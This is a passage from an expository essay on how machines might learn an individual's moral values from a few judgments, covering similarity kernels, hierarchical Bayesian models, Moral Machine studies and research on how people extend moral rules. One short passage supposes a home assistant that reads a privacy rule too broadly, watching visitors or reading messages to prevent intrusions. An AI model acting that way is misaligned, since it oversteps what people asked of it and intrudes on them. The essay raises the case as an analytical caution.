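| Parents read a five-year-old's chats | +1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| A friend reads a diary with permission | +1 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Someone reads a spouse's letters | −1 | −0.67 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| An employer reads staff's private email | −1 | −0.67 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Predicted rating | | | | +0.3 |

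The learner predicts that Maya will call the summary fine. If we lower the assumed similarity between a sixteen-year-old's chats and a five-year-old's from 0.6 to 0.2, the prediction becomes −0.1, and the verdict changes from "fine" to "wrong" even though Maya's judgments are the same. The prediction changes sign at a similarity of 0.3. Someone who thinks in terms of age would probably choose a higher similarity than this, and someone who thinks in terms of capacity might choose a lower one.

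The method also gives the variance of its prediction, 1 − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*, which is 0.51 with the first set of similarities and 0.83 with the second. The probability that Maya's rating is positive is therefore about 0.66 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, so a cautious learner would ask her in either case. If a new case has no similarity to any known one, the predicted rating is zero and the variance is 1, as they were before the learner saw any ratings. This helps with unfamiliar cases only if the kernel takes into account what makes them different. If the kernel leaves out whether a human or a machine does the reading, the learner will be no less certain about machines than about humans.

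Some errors in the similarities matter more than others. The first prediction moves only from 0.3 to 0.37 if we raise the similarity between the letters and the email by 0.3, but it falls to zero if we lower the similarity between the summary and the five-year-old's chats by the same amount.

### Do human-like similarities help a machine learn values?

People's similarity judgments are an obvious source for the kernel. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a machine learns values better when its similarities are closer to people's. They measured this closeness, known as representational alignment, by the rank correlation between the machine's similarities and the human ones over all pairs of cases.

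They first ran more than 2,300 simulations with invented morality scores from −3 to 3. An earlier version of the paper defines the similarity of two actions as 6 minus the difference between their scores, so a perfectly aligned agent had similarities that already contained the answers. When the researchers replaced some of the scores used to compute the similarities with random ones, the agents earned less reward and chose more immoral actions. Below a certain level of alignment, they did worse than an agent that ignored similarity.

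The main experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from a data set of everyday judgments about justice. They include "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe." Two hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of actions from 0 to 100, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions for ten qualities, with 20 people for each quality. The researchers averaged the ratings in both surveys.

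The machine's similarities came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists can be used to measure similarity. The other four were versions of GPT, which the researchers asked to rate how related two actions were. None of the models' similarities were very close to people's. GPT-4 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.40, and the lowest correlation was 0.06.

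Each agent used one of these sets of similarities and could not change it. In the learning phase, it had 1,000 steps and access to 25 of the 50 actions. At each step, it chose from ten randomly selected actions and received a reward close to the average human rating of its choice. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further learning. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each language model.

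Agents with more human-like similarities generally chose better among the new actions. The table gives the rank correlation between representational alignment and the average reward in this second phase. The first column uses alignment over all pairs of actions, the second over pairs within the learning set, and the third over pairs of one old and one new action.

| Quality | All pairs | Old-to-old pairs | Old-to-new pairs |
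|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten qualities, alignment on the old-to-new pairs was the best predictor of success. Wynn and colleagues had predicted this from the Gaussian process formula. In a simplified case, they proved that an error in the old-to-new similarities increases the prediction error in direct proportion, while an error in the old-to-old ones has a smaller effect that grows more slowly. The two changes of 0.3 to Maya's similarities differed in the same way. This is a problem for value learning, because the similarities that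 matter most involve cases nobody has judged yet.

The exception was predicting how hard people would find a new action, where Wynn and colleagues found no significant benefit from human-like similarities. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities for a shared notion of similarity to help.

Alignment had weaker effects during the learning phase. For morality, its correlation with average reward was 0.36, and better-aligned agents took slightly more actions rated below 50, the threshold for a bad action. Most of these extra actions scored just under 50, however, and the better-aligned agents took far fewer seriously bad actions.

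As a control, the researchers replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description and built a kernel from the differences in length. The kernel built from human similarity ratings was far better for morality, leading to about 18 bad choices in 1,000 steps on the new actions, compared with 438 for the length kernel. In the learning phase, the length kernel was better at finding long descriptions, with an average score of 80.4 against 70.2. On new descriptions it scored lower, 44.3 against 48.3, because its results depended heavily on which actions were in the learning set. The control therefore confirms that similarity in length is useless for learning morality, but only partly supports the claim that each task needs its own kernel.

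The evidence for the main result is somewhat weaker than its reported statistical significance suggests. Wynn and colleagues report very high significance even for correlations as low as 0.13, which would not be possible with only 20 language models. They seem to have counted each model's 100 runs as separate observations. A further experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the similarities directly. When they gradually moved each model's similarities toward the human ones, every model performed better. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues also used human similarity judgments to improve the representations of neural networks.

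Modern language models may not need this help with common moral opinions. Wynn and colleagues prompted nine of them with a list of earlier actions and rewards and asked them to choose the next action. Most averaged less than one immoral action per run, and the worst averaged about three. But these models had already learned a lot about what people approve of, and each reward was an average over 20 people, so the experiment doesn't test whether a machine can learn what makes Maya different from other people.

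### Similar in what respect?

People rated the similarity of the 50 actions without being told which aspects to compare. Nelson Goodman, who invented grue, would have considered the question incomplete. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, he argues that we have to say in what respect two things are similar, just as we have to give a frame of reference when we say that something moves.

Counting shared properties does not avoid this. Goodman points out that if any group of things defines a property, every pair of things shares the same number of properties. Maya's four judgments and the assistant's summary make five cases, which can form 31 groups. Any two cases appear together in eight of these groups, so the summary shares as many properties with the spouse's letters as with the five-year-old's chats.

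Counting only the important properties doesn't solve the problem either, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a passenger sorts baggage by owner and destination, while a pilot cares more about its weight. Once we specify how two things are similar, calling them similar adds nothing. Saying that the two children's chats are similar in that both writers are minors just means that both writers are minors. On this view, the 0.6 in Maya's table records somebody's earlier decision about whether age or capacity matters more, so it doesn't explain why the two cases belong together.

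Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, think that similarity can survive this objection, though they accept that the relevant respects vary. People judge a snake and a raccoon much more similar when thinking about pets. Asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically answers that both are round and fluffy, whereas an adult answers that both hold water and give it back. Beginners in physics sort problems by surface features, and experts sort them by the principles needed to solve them.

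These changes are systematic, though, and Medin and colleagues argue that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which they seem similar. In an analogy, people look for shared relations more than shared attributes. An atom is like the solar system because small bodies go round a more massive one, and it doesn't matter that the sun is hot and yellow. If Maya compares cases in this way, the assistant's summary may be closest to the employer reading staff's email. In both cases, someone with authority over a person uses a system they control to learn what that person wrote to others. If she compared attributes instead, she would notice that both children write chats and live with their parents.

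Judgments of similarity can also depend on the direction of the comparison. People tend to judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Wynn and colleagues could not represent such differences because they assumed that similarity is symmetric, as a kernel requires.

Their results partly answer Goodman's objection. A single set of similarity ratings helped agents learn nine different qualities, even though nobody told the raters in what respect to compare the actions. People must therefore share some default respects that help predict what they value. But the nine qualities are not independent tests. People who consider an action fair often also consider it honest and compassionate, so the same respects could work for most of the qualities. Medin and colleagues also warn that similarity can seem stable because researchers and participants share unstated assumptions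 about what is relevant. Raters who saw one morally loaded action after another may have taken "similar" to mean partly "similarly bad".

Goodman's view suggests another explanation for the exception. Difficulty may depend on features the raters mostly ignored, such as how much effort an action takes. If so, ratings of similarity in effort might have helped where the general similarity ratings did not. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the one that people differ in their abilities.

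Human-like similarities therefore seem a reasonable default for familiar kinds of cases. They are less useful for the assistant's summary, because people don't yet agree on whether a machine reading a message is like a person reading it. The average similarity in a survey could be 0.45 even if some people considered the two equivalent and others considered them unrelated.

### When a small difference reverses the verdict

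Even when it is clear in which respects to compare two cases, similarity can fail if one feature outweighs everything else they have in common. Goodman imagines three glasses. The first holds water, the second holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and the third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

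Moral cases are often like this. One of the 50 actions in the study by Wynn and colleagues is to stop taking a friend to work after he gets fired. This is reasonable, since he no longer has a job to go to. Changing "fired" to "engaged" keeps nearly every word the same but makes the action seem petty. A later section reports how rewording moral scenarios affects language models' predictions.

A Gaussian process is likely to be confidently wrong about such pairs. Suppose a learner knows only that Maya thinks it is fine for a friend to read a diary with permission, and its kernel gives this case a similarity of 0.95 to reading the diary without permission. It predicts a rating of 0.95 for the second case, with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so it would have no reason to ask her. Her actual rating would presumably be −1, more than six standard deviations away.

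Correcting the learner creates a different problem, because it can then fit both ratings only by giving the two cases weights of +20 and −20. Suppose a new case has a similarity of 0.50 to the diary with permission and 0.48 to the diary without it. The predicted rating is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4. If we swap the two similarities, it is −0.4. The sign of the prediction therefore depends on a difference of 0.02, which is much smaller than the disagreement one would expect between two people rating the similarity of the same pair. Allowing for errors in Maya's ratings would keep the weights smaller, but the learner would then treat part of a real moral difference as error.

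The obvious remedy is a kernel that gives permission more weight. People's similarity judgments probably do this already, since most people would not consider the two diary cases 95% alike. Shepard and Kannappan's simulation suggests that such judgments could develop through repeated experience of a boundary, which makes the cases on either side of it seem less alike. Learning this way helps only with features that have mattered often enough before. Nobody has had the necessary experience with new features, such as whether a machine does the reading.

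A learner can also keep a separate kernel for each respect in which cases can be similar, such as age, capacity or consent, and learn from a person's judgments how much weight to give each. This would work for consent if Maya judged both diary cases. It would not work for age and capacity, because in all four of her judgments the minors are exactly the people who can't manage their own affairs. Both kernels therefore give the same similarities between the known cases, and any mixture of the two fits her ratings equally well. The kernels differ only in how similar they make the sixteen-year-old to the five-year-old and to the adults, and Maya's judgments contain no information about that.

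## What is gained by learning how people's values vary before learning one person's?

A learner can't tell from Maya's four judgments whether age or capacity matters to her, but other people may have judged cases in which age and capacity would lead to different verdicts. Their judgments are evidence about Maya only if values vary between people in some regular way. With data on enough people, a learner can estimate how regular the variation is. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this and uses the result as its prior for each individual, so it can infer more from a few judgments by a new person.

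### One marble from a new bag

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain the idea with an example from Nelson Goodman. Suppose we draw 20 marbles from each of 20 bags in a stack, and ten bags yield only black marbles and ten yield only white ones. We then draw one black marble from a new bag in the stack. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of a bag, but here it seems safe to bet that the others are black too.

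The bet relies on a belief we learned from the other bags, that all the marbles in any one bag have the same colour. Goodman called this kind of belief, about what kind of hypothesis is likely to be true, an overhypothesis.

The model has three levels. At the bottom are the marbles we have seen. Above them is the share of black marbles in each bag. At the top are two numbers that describe the whole stack: β is the average share of black marbles, and α measures how mixed the bags tend to be. If α is close to zero, nearly every bag has a single colour. If α is large, every bag has roughly the same mixture as the stack as a whole. For given values of α and β, a learner who has drawn n marbles from a bag, k of them black, expects the share of black marbles in that bag to be

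(αβ + k) / (α + n)

The overhypothesis works like α imaginary marbles, a share β of them black, added to the real ones. Kemp and colleagues' model starts with expected values of 1 for α and one half for β. With these values, drawing one black marble from a new bag gives an expected share of black marbles of 1.5/2, or 0.75. A learner that can't revise α and β gives this answer however many other bags it has seen. The hierarchical model learns from the 20 single-colour bags that α is small, so its answer is 0.99. An α of 0.02, for example, gives 1.01/1.02.

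Suppose instead that each of the 20 bags was mixed, with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% black marbles. An α of about 14 matches this spread, so drawing one black marble from a new bag raises the expected share of black marbles in that bag only from 0.25 to 0.30. What we can infer from one marble therefore depends on what we have learned about bags.

People reason similarly. In a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined visiting an island and meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was obese and had brown skin. They concluded that nearly everyone in the tribe had brown skin but that far fewer were obese. Kemp and colleagues reproduced this pattern with their model by replacing bags with tribes. A later section reports experiments on how people learn overhypotheses about moral rules.

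An overhypothesis can also apply to things the learner has never seen. Suppose the marble from the new bag is green. A learner who believes that each bag has a single colour will expect the rest to be green, but one who believes that each bag is either all black or all white will have no idea what to expect. Both beliefs fit the first 20 bags. Young children seem to acquire beliefs of the more general kind. In a 2002 experiment by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds learned made-up names for four kinds of object from two examples of each, which had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks of training, the children saw a new object with a new name and had to choose which of three others shared the name. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, although children that age don't normally choose by shape.

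The model also predicts which data would be most useful to collect. If we can draw only 64 marbles and want to learn whether bags generally have a single colour, the best plan is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags is less useful because it covers only two bags, and drawing one from each of 64 bags provides no evidence about whether colours are mixed within a bag. For value learning, this suggests asking many people at least two related questions each. Asking each person only one question can show how common each opinion is, but not which opinions go together.

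This approach still needs initial assumptions. Kemp and colleagues had to choose a prior for α and β, though their results depend little on its details. They also assumed that the new bag came from the same stack.

### Pulling a person toward the group

When the unknown is a quantity such as a rating, the simplest hierarchical model uses normal distributions. Suppose people's true ratings have mean μ and variance τ², and each answer a person gives includes an error with variance σ². If a person's n answers average x̄, the best estimate of that person's true rating is

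μ + w(x̄ − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Statisticians call the pull toward the group average shrinkage. It is strong when a person has given few answers, when the answers are noisy, or when people are much alike. For example, suppose Maya's neighbours rate monitoring children's messages at +2 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5, and τ² and σ² are both 1. If Maya answers −2 once, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 0. If she gives four answers that average −2, w is 0.8 and the estimate is −1.2.

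Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produced a hit) over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. A version of shrinkage that estimates the spread from the data gave each player's own record a weight of only 0.21. The total squared error, on a scale that makes the players comparable, fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players.

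Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He started the season batting .400, and shrinkage reduced his estimate to .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, which was slightly closer to his own early average. Efron and Morris had included him because his other years showed he was exceptionally good, but the formula treated much of his early average as luck.

Shrinkage can reduce the total error over a population while misrepresenting the people whose values are unusual. If most of Maya's neighbours approve of monitoring, for example, a learner will treat her first objections to it partly as noise. Such errors matter more for values than for baseball, because people with unusual values have the most to lose from a machine that assumes they are like everyone else.

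One repair is to limit how far an estimate can move from a person's own record. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, Efron and Morris got an estimate of .351 for Clemente, very close to the truth. But the limit made the estimate less accurate for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316, because it lowered his estimate from .244 under full shrinkage to .218. One can't tell from 45 attempts alone that Clemente was talented and Munson was unlucky. A value learner is in a better position because it can ask more questions, and it should ask them of people whose first answers look unusual.

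### Inferring the principles behind choices

A learner can also shrink people toward smaller groups whose members have more in common. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, do this in a model of how people learn to weigh one another's interests. Let R_i be the welfare of person i. A selfish person maximizes R_i alone. A person who also cares about others maximizes

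U_i = (1 − γ_i) R_i + γ_i Σ_j a_ij R_j

Here γ_i is how much other people count overall to person i, and a_ij is how much i cares about a particular person j. The researchers call this a recursive utility calculus because each person's utility is built from the utilities of others. For example, suppose γ is 0.4 and Maya can give up 5 units of welfare so that her brother gains 12. If a is 0.5, helping him changes her utility by 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0.5 × 12, or −0.6, so she would rather not help. If a is 0.8, the change is +0.84 and she helps.

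A learner that had to find a separate a_ij for every pair of people would know nothing about how Maya treats strangers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore derive these numbers from a few principles:

a_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_ip f_p(i, j)

Each f_p is 1 if the relationship for principle p holds between i and j, and 0 otherwise. The relationships include being family, belonging to the same group, having a history of returning favours, belonging to a wider cooperative community, and being a person. The weight w_ip is how much i cares about principle p, and φ_ij is any special attachment i has to j. A sixth principle, concern for oneself, sets γ. If Maya gives family a high weight, the learner can predict how she would treat a cousin she has just discovered.

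The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer each person's weights from their choices, assuming that the choices follow the Boltzmann pattern. It also assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution centered on the average for that person's group. It infers these group averages together with the individual weights.

In the simulations, a learner watched a society of 20 agents in two groups. In some choices, an agent could give up welfare so that another gained more. In others, it decided which of two agents would benefit. The amounts differed every time, so the learner could not rely on memorizing behaviour. It mostly observed its own family and group, as a child would. It quickly learned these agents' weights but remained very uncertain about the other group's, even after seeing between 500 and 2,000 choices in total. A group average is a good substitute for data on an individual,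 but the learner still needs data on the group.

The simulated agents chose exactly as the model assumes, so the simulations test whether the inference works if people choose that way, but not whether they do.

### How the model explains changes in values

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also model how learners come to hold values of their own. They propose that people have meta-values, which are preferences about what values to have. One is external alignment, in which a learner moves her weights toward those of the people she cares about. A child who comes to care about the neighbours because her mother does will then partly adopt the neighbours' values too. The other is internal alignment, in which a learner changes her principles to fit her attachments. In the researchers' example, a father with homophobic views who discovers that his child is gay can resolve the conflict by giving more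 weight to people in general and less to his old idea of who belongs to his group.

They then simulated a society over many generations, starting with agents who cared mainly about family and group. In each generation, some agents formed an attachment to another agent chosen at random. When 5% did so, values hardly changed. With 15%, concern for everyone eventually replaced the narrower values, and with 25% this took only three generations. But when agents formed attachments mostly to those they already interacted with, the change took about ten generations even at 25%. Without internal alignment, values stayed almost the same at all of these rates.

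The figures of three and ten generations depend on attachment rates and adjustment rules that the researchers chose, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a person's values can change in a predictable direction. If Maya became close to a teenage niece who resented being monitored, the model would predict that she would start to give more weight to teenagers generally. A learner that only shrinks her answers toward her neighbours' would not predict this.

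Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that machines could acquire values in the same way, with meta-values that depend partly on the people they observe. This seems riskier than using the model to predict Maya, because external alignment passes on the values of whoever the learner cares about most. The researchers note that this person could be a demagogue as easily as a saint.

### Predicting five judgments from eight

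*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar model to real people. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each dilemma, the car can stay on course or swerve, and each choice kills different characters. These include children, elderly people, doctors, criminals and pets, and some pedestrians are crossing on a red light. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

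The model first translates the characters into 18 abstract features, such as being female, elderly or a doctor. If x is the list of features among those whom a choice would save, the utility of that choice for person i is the weighted sum

u_i(x) = w_iᵀx

The probability that the person chooses to swerve depends on the difference between the two utilities:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i(swerve) − u_i(stay)))

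Suppose someone gives each child a weight of 1.2 and each elderly person a weight of 0.5. If swerving saves one child and staying saves two elderly people, the difference is 0.2 and the probability of swerving is 0.55.

Each person's weights come from a distribution for the group:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the list of average weights. The diagonal of the table Σ_g gives the variance of each weight within the group, and the other entries are covariances, which describe how the weights vary together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left covariances out of their simulations for simplicity. Covariances let the learner infer one weight from another. If the weights on infants and pregnant women have a correlation of 0.6, then finding that someone's weight on infants is one standard deviation above average raises their expected weight on pregnant women by 0.6 standard deviations.

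To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 judgments of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents. They fitted the model to samples of 4 to 128 people, using eight judgments from each person, and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights | What a comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Each character | One set for everyone | With benchmark 2: the gain from abstract features |
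| Benchmark 2 | Each abstract feature | One set for everyone | With the full model: the gain from individual weights |
| Benchmark 3 | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, learned independently | With the full model: the gain from the group distribution |
| Full model | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, linked by the group | |

The full model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew, although it never had more than eight judgments from any one person. Benchmark 3 did not improve, because it can't use one person's answers to learn about another. This is good evidence that other people's judgments help predict an individual's. It is less clear which part of the group distribution helps, the averages or the covariances, since benchmark 3 lacks both.

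The held-back judgments also closely resembled the ones the model learned from, with the same characters in new combinations. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether weights learned in one kind of dilemma carry over to others. That test would be closer to the problem Maya poses.

### What Maya's neighbours can contribute

Suppose a hundred of Maya's neighbours all agree with her four judgments. Each neighbour has also said whether parents may read a sixteen-year-old's chats without asking, and whether a sixteen-year-old should be able to see a doctor in confidence.

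| Neighbours' view on seeing a doctor in confidence | Parents may read the chats | Parents may not read the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Should be able to (60 people) | 6 | 54 |
| Should not (40 people) | 28 | 12 |

Before asking Maya anything more, a learner that treats her as a typical neighbour gives a probability of 0.34 that she would let parents read the chats. If she then says that a sixteen-year-old should be able to see a doctor in confidence, the probability falls to 0.10. If she says the opposite, it rises to 0.70. One answer about a different subject nearly separates the age rule from the capacity rule, because the neighbours' answers connect the two subjects. (A full model would pull 0.10 and 0.70 slightly toward the average, since they rest on small numbers.)

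The connection can mislead the model. Maya may favour confidential appointments because they help teenagers get treatment early, but think parents should know about everything else. Because her answer is typical of people who value teenagers' independence, the model would infer that she values it too. It would need more of her judgments, or her reasons, to detect the mistake.

A language model may have learned many such connections from its training text. A later section considers whether the model does this kind of Bayesian inference when it learns from examples in a prompt.

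### When features don't simply add up

The models discussed so far give each feature a fixed weight, an assumption that moral particularists reject. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses about 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions, all choices between two groups of pedestrians, to find where this assumption fails.

With so many different dilemmas, the cases where a simple model differs most from the data are often flukes, so they can be a poor guide to improving the model. In one dilemma, the car was heading for four people, and a dog and three cats were in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents let the people die, compared with only 11.3% to 25.5% in 44 very similar dilemmas.

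Scientific regret minimization avoids this by comparing the simple model with a neural network trained on the same data. The network is hard to interpret, but with enough data its predictions are closer to people's real tendencies than the recorded choices in any one dilemma are. For the fluke, the network predicted 16.8%. Where the simple model and the network disagree, the simple model has probably missed something predictable. Researchers then work out what it missed, add that to the simple model and repeat the comparison.

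Their starting model added up the values of the characters, with a penalty for swerving and another for crossing illegally. It failed when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal, so in one such dilemma the model predicted that 70% of respondents would let the person die, but only 30% did. Most people seem to put humans before animals regardless of the traffic signal, so the researchers added this as a separate principle.

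| Model | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, plus principles such as humans before animals | 76.0% |
| The same, with further principles and combinations of up to three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Some of the added combinations are subtle. Suppose people must choose between saving a girl and saving an old woman, and we add an adult woman to each side. In a model that adds up weights, the two additions cancel out. In the data, they cancel when the girl is crossing legally, but when she is crossing illegally, they make people less willing to save her side. This may be because people excuse a child who is alone but expect an adult to know better. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a new preregistered experiment. They found three of the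 four differences they expected, and no difference in seven of the eight cases where they expected none. Another experiment confirmed that people choose to save a criminal over a dog less often than they save other humans over one.

The whole procedure raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points over the model that adds up values and penalties, so fixed weights are a good approximation for most of these dilemmas. But in dilemmas with people crossing illegally, the simple model often predicted the opposite of the majority's verdict. A value learner could do serious harm in such cases while scoring well on average.

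A model that lets "the reader is a parent" count differently for a five-year-old and a sixteen-year-old needs combinations of features, but there are far too many to learn from one person. Even in the Moral Machine, a straightforward list of three-way combinations has more than 11,000 entries. It would be better to find the important combinations in data from many people, then use a hierarchical model to learn how much each combination matters to Maya. This would take a lot of data, since the neural network did worse than the simple models until the data set was large.

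### Features that nobody put on the list

Scientific regret minimization can find new combinations of the recorded features, but the neural network takes only those features as input. Researchers chose the features by hand in all the models above. Like a kernel, a hierarchical model that leaves out whether a machine does the reading will give the same prediction, 0.10 or 0.70, for the assistant's summary as for parents reading the chats themselves.

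In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the choice of features. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and illegal protest. In a survey of 101 people, about 17 judged each scenario, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support". For each action, an algorithm grouped scenarios that drew a similar mix of answers, and a language model named features that were common in one group and rare in the others. For stealing, these included "urgent need" and "food for family", but also "snacks from cafeteria". The researchers then learned a weight for each feature and used the weights to predict which group a scenario belonged to, and therefore how most people would judge it.

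Morlat and colleagues report that this method matched the majority's answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when they asked the same language models directly for a verdict. Their detailed results, which the table averages over the prompts they tried, imply a smaller gain.

| Language model | Asked directly | With grouping and named features |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 60% |
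| Llama 8B | 51% | 57% |
| Qwen 80B | 45% | 59% |

The figure for Llama when asked directly is unreliable because the model often failed to give one of the three permitted answers. All three models are fairly weak by 2026 standards, so the advantage over a stronger one could be smaller still. The language models also seem to have read all 50 scenarios for an action, including those the researchers later used as tests, before naming the features, which would make the method look better than it is. Results varied greatly by action, from 82–94% for killing to protect to 22–38% for lying out of self-interest.

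The method's accuracy seems to depend much more on the learned weights than on how scenarios are grouped. Without the weights, accuracy fell to between 17% and 40%. A standard clustering algorithm produced groups that matched the majority's answers about as well as the method's own, although they were coarser and less stable.

Naming features automatically improves on a fixed list because a language model can propose features that the researchers never thought of. But it looks for features that distinguish cases people have already judged differently. If nobody has judged a case in which a machine reads the messages, the method won't find that feature. The method also predicts the majority's answer, so predicting Maya's would require adding something like Kim and colleagues' individual weights.

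An overhypothesis might still help with the machine. Suppose the neighbours have judged parents, teachers, employers and friends who read someone's messages, and those who object to one of these readers usually object to all of them. The learner could then conclude that people's views on reading without consent rarely depend on who the reader is. The machine would be a new value of a familiar feature, like the green marble, and the learner could predict that Maya's view of parents reading the chats extends to the assistant. This works only if the assistant counts as a reader. Neighbours who object to every human reader may not object to a spam filter, even though it also processes messages.

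## How do people extend moral rules from a few examples?

People also have to generalize from a few examples, most obviously when they learn moral rules as children. Parents rarely explain exactly what a rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) point out in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that parents' moral instruction to young children mostly consists of commands such as "no!" or "don't!" Yet even three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of rules.

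The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children use statistical inference to work out what the examples leave open. In *Rational rules* (2021), he uses general-purpose learning methods to explain why people read many rules as bans on doing something but not on letting it happen, and why they assume that anything not forbidden is allowed. If he is right, a machine could learn the same way and might extend Maya's rules much as she expects other people to.

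### Why narrower rules gain

Nichols's main tool is the size principle, which also explained why three similar hormone levels suggest a narrow healthy range. If a hypothesis h covers size(h) cases and the n examples are random picks from those cases, then

P(examples | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

If one hypothesis is half the size of another, each example that fits both therefore doubles the odds in favor of the smaller one. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls a number below six 12 times in a row. Any of the dice could produce these rolls. But if she has one of each, the probability that she picked the six-sided die rises from 0.20 before the first roll to 0.26 after it and 0.83 after the twelfth. The probability that she picked the ten-sided die falls from 0.20 to 0.002 over the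 12 rolls.

Moral rules can be nested like this too. An act-based rule forbids producing an outcome, while a consequence-based rule also forbids allowing it. Suppose the consequence-based version covers twice as many cases, and a child hears about four violations in which someone produced the outcome. The examples favour the act-based version by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. A single violation in which someone allowed the outcome would rule out the act-based version. Nichols explains the distinction between intended harm and foreseen side effects in the same way, since the outcomes people intend are a subset of those they foresee.

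Suppose a home assistant learns that Maya objects to reading a spouse's letters. If it infers an act-based rule, it won't read anyone's letters. If it infers a consequence-based rule, it will try to stop anyone from reading other people's letters. It might then watch Maya's visitors in case they open a drawer, or read one message to find out whether somebody plans to read ten. Most people would probably not want to give a machine such a broad task.

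But the narrow reading is sometimes wrong. May notes that people often wrong each other by omission or through side effects, for example by leaving debts unpaid or forgetting birthdays. An assistant that avoided only deliberate intrusions might leave Maya's diary open on a shared screen.

### Learning what kind of rule to expect

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants inferred an act-based rule from just one example of an agent intentionally causing an outcome. With the sizes above, one example favours an act-based rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants may already have expected rules to be act-based.

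Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that this expectation is an overhypothesis. Most of the rules people learn are act-based, so they expect the next one to be act-based too, much as someone who has drawn from many single-colour bags expects the next bag to have a single colour. Ayars and Nichols tested this by changing the rules that people had just learned:

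- In one study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome.
- In another, participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to read the new rule as consequence-based.
- The last study used laws. Some participants read examples of laws that punish only deliberate acts, and others read examples of laws that punish accidents too. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

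The contrast between one rule and three is the most informative because it suggests that the expectation strengthens with the number of rules, as learning an overhypothesis requires. The studies also suggest that a value learner trained mostly on safety regulations, which often make people responsible for preventing harm, may interpret Maya's remarks about privacy as orders to prevent every intrusion.

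### Whom a rule covers

The size principle also applies to who must obey a rule. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In three of the study's four versions, the inhabitants were divided into two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. The fourth version had only one group. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, and described each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

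The researchers varied the size of the group that supplied the examples. If Glerks are only 20% of the population, four Glerks in a row would be a suspicious coincidence under a rule that applies to everyone. A learner that starts out considering a Glerk-only rule and a universal rule equally likely should then favour the Glerk-only rule by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. The researchers also ran the 20% and 80% versions with 120 children aged five to eight.

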